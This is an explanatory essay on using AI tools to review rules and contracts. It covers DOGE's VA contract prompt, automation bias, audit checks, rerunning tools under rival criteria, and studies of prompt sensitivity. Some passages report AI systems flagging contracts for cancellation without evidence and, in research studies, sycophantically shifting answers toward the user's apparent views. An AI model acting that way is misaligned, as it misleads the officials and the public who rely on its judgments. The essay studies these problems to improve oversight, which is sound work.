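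One argument for this procedure is that old rules tend to survive because nobody has to justify keeping them, and a default of elimination corrects for that. Another is that the tool has already written a reason for each deletion it recommends, so a reviewer who agrees needn't write one. But that doesn't explain why the procedure treats the two kinds of disagreement differently. The tool also writes a reason when it recommends keeping a section, yet a reviewer can overrule that recommendation in one sentence.

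US administrative law puts the burden nearly the other way round. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision on car safety, agencies have had to give a reasoned explanation for repealing a rule, but usually not for leaving one alone. HUD would eventually have to defend each deletion to the public and perhaps in court, which would be easier if its experts had written more than a sentence about each one.

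In its slides, DOGE also promised agencies time savings of more than 90 percent and advised their policy and legal teams to "focus on editing". A reviewer who looked up the statute behind every section would use up much of the time saved. An agency can have either a very fast review or a fully independent one, and it should decide which before telling the public that a person checks every case.

### How the veterans' contracts tool chose what to cancel

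HUD's reviewers had several sentences in which to disagree, while some staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had only 255 characters. This limit predates the VA's AI tool, but the tool's output was used in the same effort to cut contracts.

In February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and VA had about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, joined DOGE's team there on 17 March. ProPublica reports that he wrote the first version of the tool the next day, using AI to help write the code. The tool eventually flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", his word for those that VA could cancel.

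ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* includes long extracts from the prompt. Lavingia told the model to sort contracts by their distance from patients. It was to spare level 0, "direct patient care" such as a bedside nurse, and level 1, necessary consultants whose work VA couldn't bring in-house. Contracts "multiple layers removed from veterans care" and services that VA employees could easily take over were munchable.

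Lavingia never defined "direct patient care", and the examples he gave differed from one part of the prompt to another. One list has physical examinations, medical procedures and giving medication. A longer one adds the supply of medical products and the "maintenance of critical medical equipment". Neither list shows whether to count a hospital's internet connection, which nurses and doctors use to see patients' records. The model classed internet contracts as several layers removed from care and marked them munchable.

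The levels assume that work done further from the patient matters less, which is a policy stance. In *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, an article from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the reporter Brandon Roberts calls this a "baked-in assumption". Someone could reasonably defend it, since a hospital short of money may want to protect its nurses first. But nurses depend on the people who repair equipment and keep records, so cancelling those contracts could harm patients just as cancelling a nurse's shift could.

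Parts of the prompt also conflicted. Lavingia listed "healthcare technology management" as munchable, but hospitals use this term for maintaining medical equipment, which he had told the model to spare. He also listed "case abstracts, casefinding, follow-up services", which are the standard tasks of a cancer registry, although they sound like office work. Cancer registries collect the records that doctors use to study treatments. ProPublica later reported that hospital staff had warned colleagues about cancelled registry contracts, one of which DOGE had marked "for immediate termination".

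The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or roughly 2,500 words. It used this excerpt to assess whether VA needed the contract and to extract the contract's value, although public databases already had the correct figures. According to ProPublica, it valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth only thousands. Finding contracts related to DEI was one of the administration's aims, but the model flagged very few, probably because the opening pages of a contract seldom mention DEI.

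### A default of cancelling

For one contract, the model filled in every field with "not found" but flagged the contract anyway. Its explanation began "Without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support" and went on to assume that the services were administrative. The contract was for inspecting and maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients who can't move themselves, and its text describes the lifts as "critical safety devices". The prompt's list of exemptions covered this contract, so the model should not have flagged it.

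The model had treated a lack of evidence for keeping the contract as a reason to cancel it. In the extracts ProPublica published, Lavingia gave the model no label for contracts it couldn't assess and allowed "N/A" only for modifications to existing contracts.

The threshold formula shows how odd this default is. If one in ten VA contracts is unneeded, a reader who knows nothing else about a contract should assume a 0.1 probability that it is unneeded. Cancelling it would make sense only if losing a needed contract were less than a ninth as bad as keeping an unneeded one. VA had said it would avoid cuts that directly affected care, which suggests a view closer to the opposite. A sensible tool would have set such a contract aside so that someone could find the missing pages.

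Lavingia also revised the prompt to make the model flag more contracts. A section headed "Important clarifications based on past analysis errors" listed three things as munchable: drug lifecycle management, backup administrative staff, and extensions of building work that had no direct tie to patient care. He told ProPublica that the list probably came from a session in which someone at DOGE had complained, "It's not being aggressive enough." ProPublica found no clarification that corrected the model for flagging too much.

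Each of these changes may have been reasonable by itself. But if a team corrects only the cancellations that the model missed, the list of flagged contracts will keep growing without anyone having to decide how many wrong cancellations are acceptable. Elsewhere in the prompt, Lavingia asked the model to "be more aggressive about termination" for contracts under which an agency orders goods or services as needed. This lowers the threshold for these contracts by an unknown amount.

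The prompt also lists 17 exceptions to protect audits, inspections and safety reviews from cuts. The model still flagged many such contracts as "soft services", which suggests that the longer list of things to cut outweighed the exceptions.

### The defence of the tool

Lavingia partly blames the tool's mistakes on a lack of time and proper software. He had to use an older OpenAI model because VA already had a contract for it, and he thought it was impossible to review every contract by hand within 30 days. He also says VA staff corrected the wrong dollar figures. His main defence is that the tool only made suggestions. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica, adding that VA terminated no contract "without human review".

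The policy also predated him. Two weeks before he arrived, VA announced that it would cancel 585 contracts. It said it had spared contracts that directly support veterans or provide services VA can't perform itself, and had typically cancelled work it could do in-house. The prompt follows this policy fairly closely, though "direct patient care" is narrower than direct support for veterans because it leaves out work such as telling families about burial benefits.

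The prompt also did not mention that VA had a hiring freeze and was planning to cut about 80,000 jobs, yet the model flagged more than 500 contracts because VA staff could supposedly take over the work easily. Lavingia agreed that some of this work might be better left to contractors. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that contractors are often cheaper for such tasks and that moving the work in-house could take staff away from patients.

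VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the vetting of contracts "a commonsense precedent". In a statement to ProPublica in June 2025, he attributed the decisions to "careful and methodical multilevel reviews by VA employees", including the specialists responsible for each contract, and said the cancellations would not harm veterans' care. If his account is right, the prompt's flaws mattered much less than they seem to, because people who knew the contracts checked the list.

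### How VA reviewed its contracts

The most detailed evidence about these reviews comes from VA's inspector general, who reported in September 2026 after two senators asked for an investigation. Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026) describes a review on 21 February 2025, about a month before Lavingia wrote the tool. Officials had less than 11 hours to examine a list of 1,049 contracts and orders, get approval from senior officials and report back. Some offices didn't finish, but VA's senior advisers and DOGE ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway.

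VA's questionnaire for these reviews asked whether a contract provided direct care or needed skills that VA couldn't hire. The questions were reasonable, but staff had little time to answer them. In an internal email, managers told staff to justify keeping a contract in one sentence of at most 255 characters, explaining why it was "essential" to the health service's legal purposes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *VA terminates 585 'non-mission-critical or duplicative' contracts*, VA said its specialists "were given the option to stop a cancellation" if they thought it would harm veterans. Cancelling was therefore the default, as deletion was at HUD.

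The review did catch mistakes. In a letter published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025), Democratic and independent lawmakers quote VA as saying it "rapidly reversed and restored" services after hearing from experts in radiation safety, suicide prevention and other fields. The number of planned cancellations fell from more than 870 to 585 within about a week. The lawmakers argue that VA changed course only after someone leaked the list. On either account, the experts knew enough to correct the list, but VA made full use of their knowledge only after it had ordered the cancellations.

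The published figures don't show how many of the tool's flags the reviewers rejected. The inspector general examined 2,210 contracts and orders and found that VA had terminated 435, worth about $1.1 billion. Mordowanec (2026), in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*, reports that VA had reinstated the other 1,775 or never terminated them. Those 1,775 are 80 percent of the total, but that isn't the share of flags reviewers rejected. About 1,300 entries on one list that VA sent to Congress were orders that had reached their normal end, including orders for wheelchair ramps and surgical implants, so reviewers had not saved them from termination.

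The inspector general also found that the reviews generally complied with the requirements for terminating contracts (Heckman, 2026, *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*). The contracting officers deserve credit for this, but an officer can follow the procedure perfectly and still end a contract that the hospital needs.

None of this shows how carefully staff later reviewed the AI tool's list. Lavingia says he put the munchable contracts at the top and the others below, then passed the list on. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that VA later cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research, though VA might have cancelled them without the tool. Many employees told ProPublica that they couldn't tell who made the final decisions, so VA may not know how often reviewers overruled a flag.

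### Whether human review cures the problem

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated advice too much and discount other information. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained the bias by how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks tends to stop checking the one that a machine seems to be handling well. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting mistakes, acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems that the tool didn't point out. A reviewer at the licensing agency could therefore approve a bad repeal and also miss a useless rule that the tool left alone.

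Defaults influence people's choices even when no AI is involved. For *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42 percent agreed, compared with 82 percent who stayed donors when they were enrolled unless they opted out, although switching took only a click. Defaults should have less influence on an official who knows a regulation well than on a survey respondent, but an official with hundreds of regulations to review has more reason to accept them.

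Experiments with language models have found similar problems. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors, who scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for the others. All the doctors were free to ignore the advice and had taken 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The experiment was small, but it casts doubt on whether a warning and a training course are enough.

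Giving reviewers more time to investigate may not be enough either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged the answers of an AI system they knew was usually, but not always, right. In one, participants researched the questions online and became more confident in the system's answers, even when the answers were wrong. They may have looked mainly for evidence that agreed with what they had just read. In the other, showing people arguments for both possible answers helped them when the system was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

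There is also good evidence that staff don't always defer to a tool. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where a technical fault had caused the screening tool to show some wrong scores. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong than when it was right, even though overruling the tool could require a supervisor's approval.

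One likely reason for the difference is that the hotline staff had spoken to the caller and so had information the tool lacked. *Confirmation bias* supports this explanation. It reanalysed data from earlier, more hopeful research on human oversight and concluded that the human judges had probably done well partly because they had information the models lacked. VA's contract specialists had the same advantage, since they knew what a ceiling lift was for. A HUD reviewer lacks this advantage if they read the tool's summary of a statute and check it only against the tool's explanation.

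The design of the review also matters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it. Explanations could make things worse, and helped mainly when checking the answer was much easier than working it out. For a broken cross-reference, an explanation that names the missing section is easy to check, whereas an explanation of why a contract is "multiple layers removed" from patient care only restates the prompt fluently.

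So only some human reviews make these tools safe. Review is most likely to work when reviewers know the cases independently, have time to use that knowledge, and can disagree without extra work. It also corrects only some errors. A careful VA reviewer would have noticed that ceiling lifts are safety equipment. But a reviewer told to keep only direct patient care would still have cancelled the internet service, because the problem was the criterion.

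### Checks an auditor can run

An auditor can start with the override rate, how often reviewers reject the tool's recommendation. The auditor should calculate this rate separately for recommendations to cut a rule and recommendations to keep one, because an average can hide that reviewers reject one kind much more often than the other. Suppose the licensing agency uses a threshold of 0.5, so the tool recommends cutting 500 rules and keeping 500.

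| | Tool recommends cutting | Tool recommends keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 500 | 500 |
| Recommendations that are wrong | 140 (28%) | 150 (30%) |
| Recommendations that reviewers overrule | 25 (5%) | 100 (20%) |

The tool is wrong about equally often in both directions, but reviewers are four times as likely to overrule it when it recommends keeping a rule. Even if all their corrections are right, the agency repeals 115 rules it needs. The cause might be the length of the explanations, pressure from the director or the reviewers' own views, and the auditor would have to ask.

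A low override rate may simply mean that the tool is usually right, so the auditor needs cases with known answers to interpret it. The agency could ask experts to agree on whether each of 40 rules should be cut or kept, attach the wrong recommendation to each and mix these cases in with the others. Half of the planted recommendations should favour cutting and half keeping. The share that reviewers catch in each direction is an estimate of the rescue rate. Someone must remove the planted recommendations before the agency acts on them.

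The auditor can also find out what reviewers would have decided without the tool. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment at a large machine-learning conference. The researchers randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to work without language models, allowed 912 others to use them, and compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. They also ran some of the reviews through a detector of AI-written text, since people don't always follow such instructions. An agency could run a small version by giving the same 50 rules to two groups of staff and showing the tool's recommendations to only one. If the groups disagree mostly about rules that the tool got wrong, the tool is misleading its reviewers.

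An auditor should test the staff and the tool together, because a good tool doesn't guarantee good decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of medical scenarios, but members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent. The auditor should also repeat the test after a few months, because people can change how they use a tool as they get used to it, which is the subject of *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026).

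To measure the effect of the default, the agency can randomly split a batch of flagged rules. It tells reviewers of one half that the rules will be repealed unless someone defends them, and reviewers of the other half that the rules will stay unless someone makes a case for repeal. If the first group repeals 80 percent and the second 30 percent, the default determines the outcome for half the rules.

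Other checks need only the tool and its records. An auditor can give the tool a blank page, or a contract with the main facts removed, and check the label it returns. Any label except "cannot tell" reveals a default that somebody should have chosen openly. The auditor can also check whether the reviewers' form requires more words to keep a case than to cut it, and the system's log may show how many minutes reviewers spent on each case. Reviewers who agreed to 200 deletions in an afternoon can't have read much of the law behind each one.

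The auditor can also read the prompt's revision history and note whether each revision led the tool to flag more cases or fewer. If every revision led to more, the auditor should ask whether the team ever looked for cases the tool had flagged by mistake, and ask to see any it found.

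## Running the tool again under rival criteria

An agency can find out how much a tool's list depends on a disputed choice by making the choice differently, running the tool again and comparing the results. This tests the list itself, whereas override rates and planted errors test the people who review it. Rerunning a prompted model is easy because only the prompt has to change.

### How to run the test

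1. Ask people who disagree about the policy to write rival definitions. At the hypothetical licensing agency, a salon owner could write one and a home-care client another. Each should be a definition that its author would be happy for the agency to adopt.
2. Keep everything else the same, including the cases, the model version and its settings.
3. Run the original prompt several times without changing it. Language models choose words partly at random, so the lists may differ slightly.
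4. Change one choice, run the tool again and record which cases join or leave the list. Then undo that change before making the next one.

The third step is easy to skip, but the other results mean little without it. Suppose two identical runs each flag 120 rules and have 110 in common. Ten rules have left the list and ten have joined it with no change in the criteria, so a difference of 25 rules after rewording the criteria is only weak evidence that the wording had an effect.

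An agency can change more than the definition:

| What to change | Example | What a large difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The default | Flag a rule if its purpose is unclear, or leave it alone | Missing evidence decides many cases |
| The direction of the question | "Should the agency repeal this rule?" or "Should the agency keep this rule?" | The answers depend on how someone asks |
| Loaded words | "Burdensome", or "takes more than 40 hours" | The word brings in a judgment that nobody wrote down |
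| The apparent user | An office for cutting red tape, or an office for patient safety | The model adapts to what the user seems to want |

The agency should also ask which rules to strengthen. This is a different question from whether to keep a rule, so the same rule can sensibly appear on both the "repeal" and the "strengthen" lists. For example, an old rule about storing oxygen tanks might be useless as written and badly need replacing. The "strengthen" list shows the director what the agency would have missed by looking only for rules to cut.

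### Two definitions of "outdated"

Suppose one official at the licensing agency defines an outdated rule as one "not amended in 20 years", and another defines it as one that "refers to a body or technology that no longer exists". The tool flags 300 of the 1,000 rules under the first definition and 120 under the second, and 60 rules meet both.

| | Refers to something that no longer exists | Does not | Total |
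|---|---|---|---|
| Not amended in 20 years | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Amended in the last 20 years | 60 | 640 | 700 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Together the two definitions flag 300 + 120 − 60 = 360 rules. Of these, 240 are only on the first list and 60 are only on the second, so 300 of the 360, or 83 percent, are flagged under one definition but not the other.

Part of that difference arises because one list is longer than the other. Even if the longer list included every rule on the shorter one, 180 rules would still appear on only one list. The agency can remove the effect of length by raising the 20-year threshold until the first definition also flags about 120 rules, and then comparing the lists again.

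Some rules would also be on both lists by chance. Since 30 percent of all the rules are unamended, about 36 of the 120 would be unamended even if age had nothing to do with obsolete references. The actual number is 60, so age is a weak guide to obsolescence.

The test shows the director that defining "outdated" is a decision about 300 rules, and it identifies them. It doesn't show which definition is better, or that the agency should repeal the 60 rules on both lists. One of those 60 might require aides to report injuries to a board that closed in 2003, in which case the agency should probably update the address instead of repealing the rule. Some of the 640 rules on neither list may be useless.

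The test also does not show that people disagree politically about all 300. Trying the two-reviewer test on a sample of them would help show whether the agency needs a better definition or a political decision.

### California's map of disadvantaged communities

A version of this test on a real tool showed that choices about arithmetic can matter as much as wording. CalEnviroScreen scores every California census tract, an area about the size of a neighbourhood, on its pollution and the vulnerability of its residents. The state designates the top 25 percent as "disadvantaged communities" and reserves a quarter of its carbon market revenue for them. CalEPA, the state's environmental protection agency, credits the tool with helping to direct $9.2 billion to these communities and other priority groups.

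Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023), in *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, rebuilt version 4.0 of the tool from its published documentation and reproduced all of its designations. They then made three changes, separately and in combination, which gave eight versions. The first changed how the tool puts different measurements on a common scale. The second averaged a tract's pollution and population scores instead of multiplying them. The third added survey data on illnesses such as cancer and kidney disease.

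Across the eight versions, 16.1 percent of all tracts could gain or lose the designation, a large share given that only 25 percent receive it. Changing the scale alone changed the designation of 5.3 percent of tracts.

Huynh and colleagues use two tracts to show how this happens. One scores 9.2 for pollution and 4.3 for population, and the other scores 6.5 and 6.1. Multiplying gives 39.6 for the first and 39.7 for the second, and the cut-off falls between them, so only the second gets the designation. Averaging gives 6.75 and 6.3, which puts the first tract ahead. Multiplying favours tracts where both scores are fairly high, while averaging gives more weight to a single extreme score. Neither method is a mistake, and more air quality data wouldn't settle which kind of tract should come first.

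To estimate how designation affects funding, the researchers compared tracts just above the cut-off with tracts just below it, which should otherwise be similar. Designation increased a tract's funding by 104 percent, with a plausible range of 62 to 145 percent. For about 2,000 tracts over four years, the increase came to $2.08 billion.

The changes also affected different groups in ways that would be hard to guess. Adding more illnesses would take the designation away from some tracts with large Black populations, because low birthweight, which is especially common among Black infants, counts for less when the tool includes more health measures. The tool measured breathing problems by emergency visits for asthma, which may miss immigrants who seldom use emergency rooms. Using a survey of chronic lung disease instead gave the designation to more tracts where at least 30 percent of residents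 were born abroad.

Huynh and colleagues also searched for the settings and weights that would most help or hurt one political party's districts. Changing these could raise the number of designated tracts in those districts by 39 percent or lower it by 34 percent. These figures show what an insider could do and aren't evidence that anyone did it. Huynh told LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, that people who build such a model are "implicitly deciding who gets funding and who doesn't", even if they feel they have no biases.

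One remedy they suggest is to use several versions of the tool at once. California had already decided to honour designations from both the current and previous versions, which by their calculation reduced the tool's sensitivity to modelling choices by 40.7 percent. Adding their own alternative as a third version would bring the reduction to 71 percent. The drawback is that more tracts then share the same money.

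Combining lists is also a policy choice, so an agency should think carefully before copying this remedy. When a place on the list brings funding, including everyone listed by any version favours people who might need help. At the licensing agency, the same method would put all 360 rules on either list up for repeal. Flagging only the 60 rules on both lists would be more cautious.

California has since replaced the version that Huynh and colleagues tested, so their 16.1 percent figure doesn't apply to the current map. CalEPA's *2026 Preliminary DAC Designation* (2026) says the changes in version 5.0 were large enough to require new designations, which the state finalized in September 2026. Local News Matters' *Bay Area groups push back on California map that determines disadvantaged communities* (2026) reports that more than 100 local groups objected to the draft, under which no tract in San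 Francisco's Mission district qualified.

The groups could make such specific objections because the state publishes the map and its method. *Encoding Justice with Data*, a review of similar tools, notes that California documents each version in detail and responds to public comments, while several other tools were temporarily unavailable or had no accessible documentation. Outsiders can't run this test on SweetREX because HUD has not released its prompt.

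### Running every combination

Changing one choice at a time can miss choices that matter only in combination. Multiverse analysis avoids this by running every reasonable combination. Psychologists developed the method after many published findings in their field failed to replicate. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) adapted it to tools that make or support decisions about people.

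An analyst lists every choice made in building the tool, including those nobody thought of as choices, and the reasonable options for each. The analyst then runs the tool with every combination of options, records the results and calculates how much of their variation comes from each choice.

Simson and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts which low-income Americans have public health insurance. They varied nine design choices with two to five options each, such as whether to leave out race, how to group ages and where to put the cut-off. For each of the 61,440 resulting combinations, they measured fairness by how much the model's error rates differed between racial groups, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1.

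The fairness results covered the whole scale, although most of the models performed about equally well on a common measure of accuracy. How the data were divided into training and test sets mattered most, though few people would connect that choice with fairness. Its effect also depended on the cut-off. Selecting the 10 percent of people with the lowest scores gave the least fair results with one way of dividing the data, and the fairest on average with the others. A test that changed only the cut-off could therefore have shown the 10 percent cut-off to be either the least fair or the fairest, depending on how the data were divided.

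The researchers then kept each model fixed and evaluated it in 28 different ways, such as treating all minorities as one group or using data only from Los Angeles. For 94.5 percent of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 on the scale from 0 to 1. Part of this spread probably comes from very small groups, since the score usually reflected the largest gap between any two groups, and a few unusual people in a tiny group can make that gap large. But an agency could still have gotten a good score by choosing a favorable evaluation rather than improving the model, a practice Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking".

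The number of combinations grows quickly. If the licensing agency has five choices with three options each, it has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 versions. Running each version once on 1,000 rules takes 243,000 answers, and running each five times takes more than 1.2 million. The computing may be affordable, but nobody will read 243 lists.

A small sample of combinations is often enough. Simson and colleagues found that they could identify the most important choices almost as well from a random 1 percent of their combinations as from the full set, though they could not rank the minor ones well. The agency could begin with 11 versions, the original and ten that each change one choice. It could then try a few dozen random combinations to see whether any choices interact. Simson and colleagues think even listing the choices is worthwhile, and they warn against simply adopting whichever version scores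 best.

### How much the wording of a prompt matters

With a language model, even two prompts that mean the same thing can give different lists. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that, in one test, rearranging a prompt's clauses shifted the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings. Replacing words with synonyms made little difference. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) finds that the problem mainly affects labels that depend on interpretation. The licensing agency's labels will therefore probably vary more for "burdensome" than for "cites a section that does not exist".

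Small shifts in labels can change the conclusions people draw from them. An agency might report, for example, that its home-care rules are burdensome more often than its salon rules. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested comparisons of this kind in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They used 18 models, with several prompts each, to produce 13 million labels. Then they tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with the models' labels and once with trusted labels, mostly from people.

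With the best models, the two sets of labels led to different conclusions about 31 percent of the time. The rate was as low as 5 percent for recognising humour, but for some models it exceeded 65 percent on tasks such as classifying ideology. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. But the researchers found that accurate labels didn't guarantee a correct conclusion, especially when the difference between two groups was close to the threshold for statistical significance.

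Baumann and colleagues also report that prompt style, such as whether a prompt is detailed or includes examples, explained less than 1 percent of the variation in these errors that their analysis could account for. No style reliably prevented wrong conclusions. Wording still matters, because two prompts in the same style can produce different labels, so an agency that refines its prompt should still test it against others. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends comparing at least two models as well as two prompts where possible.

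The effect of loaded words is easier to predict. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about disputed political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They worded each question in two ways, for example using either "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". The answers moved towards the side that typically uses the term. Changing the wording reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for the three closed models.

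On multiple-choice questions, the rate was 20.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and at most 0.9 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An agency therefore needs to test the model it will use rather than rely on the average for closed models. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also found that adding a slanted assumption to a question generally had a larger effect than changing a term. A prompt that begins "Excessive licensing rules keep people out of work" would need its own test, even if the rest were neutral.

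Some of these shifts may be reasonable, because two political terms rarely mean exactly the same thing. Asking opposite questions is a stricter test. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, such as whether a hospital may override a patient's refusal of treatment. They asked whether the models agreed that the people involved "should" take an action, and separately that they "should not". Four small models rejected about three quarters of the proposals in both forms. People who read a sample of the answers confirmed the problem but found that forcing the models to choose between "agree" and "disagree" had exaggerated it.

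Commercial models were mostly steadier, but their agreement with one another still fell from 73 percent to 59 percent when the question contained "not". Elkins and Chun also removed the randomness from the models' answers, but this didn't reduce the effect of wording. An agency that uses such a setting will get the same list every time for the same question, but the list may still depend on how the question is phrased.

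### Models that follow the user's apparent wishes

A prompt often reveals what its author hopes to hear. The licensing agency's director wants a shorter rulebook, and an employee might well mention this as background at the top of the prompt. Language models tend to adapt their answers to the user's views, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models on 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply, changing only how the asker described themselves. With no description, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the asker claimed to be "a conservative Republican", the figure fell to between 14 and 43 percent. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat had much less effect, perhaps because the models'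 answers already leaned Democratic.

A prompt that doesn't describe the person asking may still not be neutral. When Törnberg and Schimmel gave the models no description and asked what answer the person wanted, the models picked the Democrats' typical answer 75 percent of the time. When asked to describe this person, the models usually suggested a researcher or a pollster. A model's account of itself may not explain how it reached its answers, but the researchers have reasonable evidence that a bare questionnaire also carries hints about who is asking. The licensing agency could run its prompt once for an office that cuts red tape, once for an office that protects patients and once with no office named. If the lists differ much more than lists from identical prompts do, the model is responding to the office as well as the rules.

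Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, show why the comparison with identical runs matters. They replayed conversations in which a model had answered a moral question and the user then disagreed. They also replayed each conversation without the user's objection, since a model sometimes changes its answer anyway. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite view, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often with the objection than without it, while the objection barely affected Claude Opus 5's answers.

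The effect of a user's opinion was about 40 points larger on questions where a model's repeated answers were divided than on questions where it always gave the same answer. This gives the agency a second use for its identical runs. The rules that the model flags in some runs but not in others are the most likely to follow the director's wishes, so staff should read those first. They should read some of the others too. In the three models that a user's opinion moved most, about half of the total effect came from questions the model had seemed sure about, because there were so many more of them.

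Huang and Zhang also found that when they asked yes-or-no questions, user disagreement often made models more likely to say "no", whichever way they phrased the question. An agency that asks only "Should we keep this rule?" could mistake this tendency for a judgment about its rules. Asking the opposite question as well helps to reveal the tendency.

### How the test can mislead

Whoever runs the test can rig it by choosing weak rivals. If the agency compares "not amended in 20 years" with "mentions a fax machine", its preferred definition will look well chosen. It could also try 30 rivals and report only the two that agree with it. Baumann and colleagues show how easy such selective reporting would be. Among the hypotheses where trusted labels showed no real difference between two groups, 94 percent had at least one combination of model and prompt that produced a statistically significant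 difference.

They recommend that researchers write down all their models and prompts in advance and report the result of every run. An agency can do the same and let its opponents write their own definitions. It should publish both sides' definitions before anyone sees a list, so that neither side can adjust its wording to get a better result.

Critics can rig the test too, by choosing a rival so strange that any tool would look arbitrary beside it. An extreme result can also come from a faulty version of the model, so someone should check that the version makes sense before anyone cites the result. *Who Is Prioritized?* (2026) models how China chooses households for Dibao, its cash aid for poor families. Four alternative versions of the model produced lists that shared 74 to 91 percent of their households with the original list. A fifth shared only 4.2 percent, but it reversed the effect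 of income and gave 144 households zero or negative values for a quantity that should have been positive.

Stable results can also be misleading, because every version may share the same disputed assumption. All eight versions of California's tool combined the same four kinds of information about pollution and residents into a single score. When Huynh and colleagues removed one kind at a time, between 7 and 17 percent of tracts changed status, depending on the kind. Someone who thinks pollution should not affect who gets affordable housing would learn little from the eight versions' agreement.

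The same could happen at the licensing agency. It might test ten definitions of "burdensome" that count hours, fees, forms and travel in different ways, and find that all ten flag the 60 supervised hours for home-care aides. That agreement would not be strong evidence against the rule if none of the ten definitions counted injuries to clients. It would show only that the rule takes a lot of time, which nobody disputed.

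## Deciding who may set the criteria

The salon owner and the home-care client can each write a sensible definition of "burdensome", and the licensing agency can rerun the tool to see which rules depend on the choice between them. Someone must still choose a definition, and the person who types the prompt will do so if nobody has decided who should.

### Whose values an expert should use

Douglas argued that experts can't avoid value judgments when the evidence is uncertain. In her 2009 book Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal, she also set a limit on them. Values may help an expert decide how much evidence is enough, but they are not a reason to believe a claim. An analyst at the licensing agency who worries about clients may want very strong evidence before she reports that the 60 supervised hours prevent no injuries. She may not report that they prevent injuries just because she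 wants to keep the rule. The same limit applies to her director, who may decide that the hours cost too much but may not have the tool describe them as useless.

The analyst still has to decide whose values to use when she judges how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Andrew Schroeder argues that scientists who inform public decisions should generally use the values of the public or its representatives instead of their own. People who dislike a scientist's politics would then have less reason to distrust the results. Kristen Intemann, writing about climate models in 2015, argued that a value judgment is legitimate if it serves research aims that the public has democratically endorsed. If the public wants a model to help coastal towns prepare for floods, for example, its builders may reasonably work harder on rare storms than on average rainfall.

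Both views seem to favour elected government, but they are hard to apply to a single rule because evidence of what the public wants can conflict. Voters may have elected a governor who promised to cut red tape, while a survey finds that most of them want home-care aides to have more training. The legislature may have passed the licensing law 40 years ago, for reasons few people remember. So what each possible decision-maker is good at also matters.

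### The people who could choose

Voters can remove elected officials, and through them their appointees. These officials also have to weigh licensing against everything else the government does, which an expert in home care does not. The main objection to letting them set the criteria is that elections rarely settle anything as specific as a definition. Voters also have less influence as officials delegate the task. Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, the other DOGE employee who reviewed the humanities grants, were political appointees in an elected president's administration, but no voter could have known what Fox would type into ChatGPT.

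A legislature debates in public and votes on a text that binds officials until the legislature changes it. But legislators can't foresee every case, and they sometimes agree on a word like "necessary" because each side can read it differently. They can also choose a criterion that is specific but bad. Ohio's legislature listed the words that count as restrictions and ordered a 30 percent cut, which gave the word count clear legal authority but did not make it a better measure of burden.

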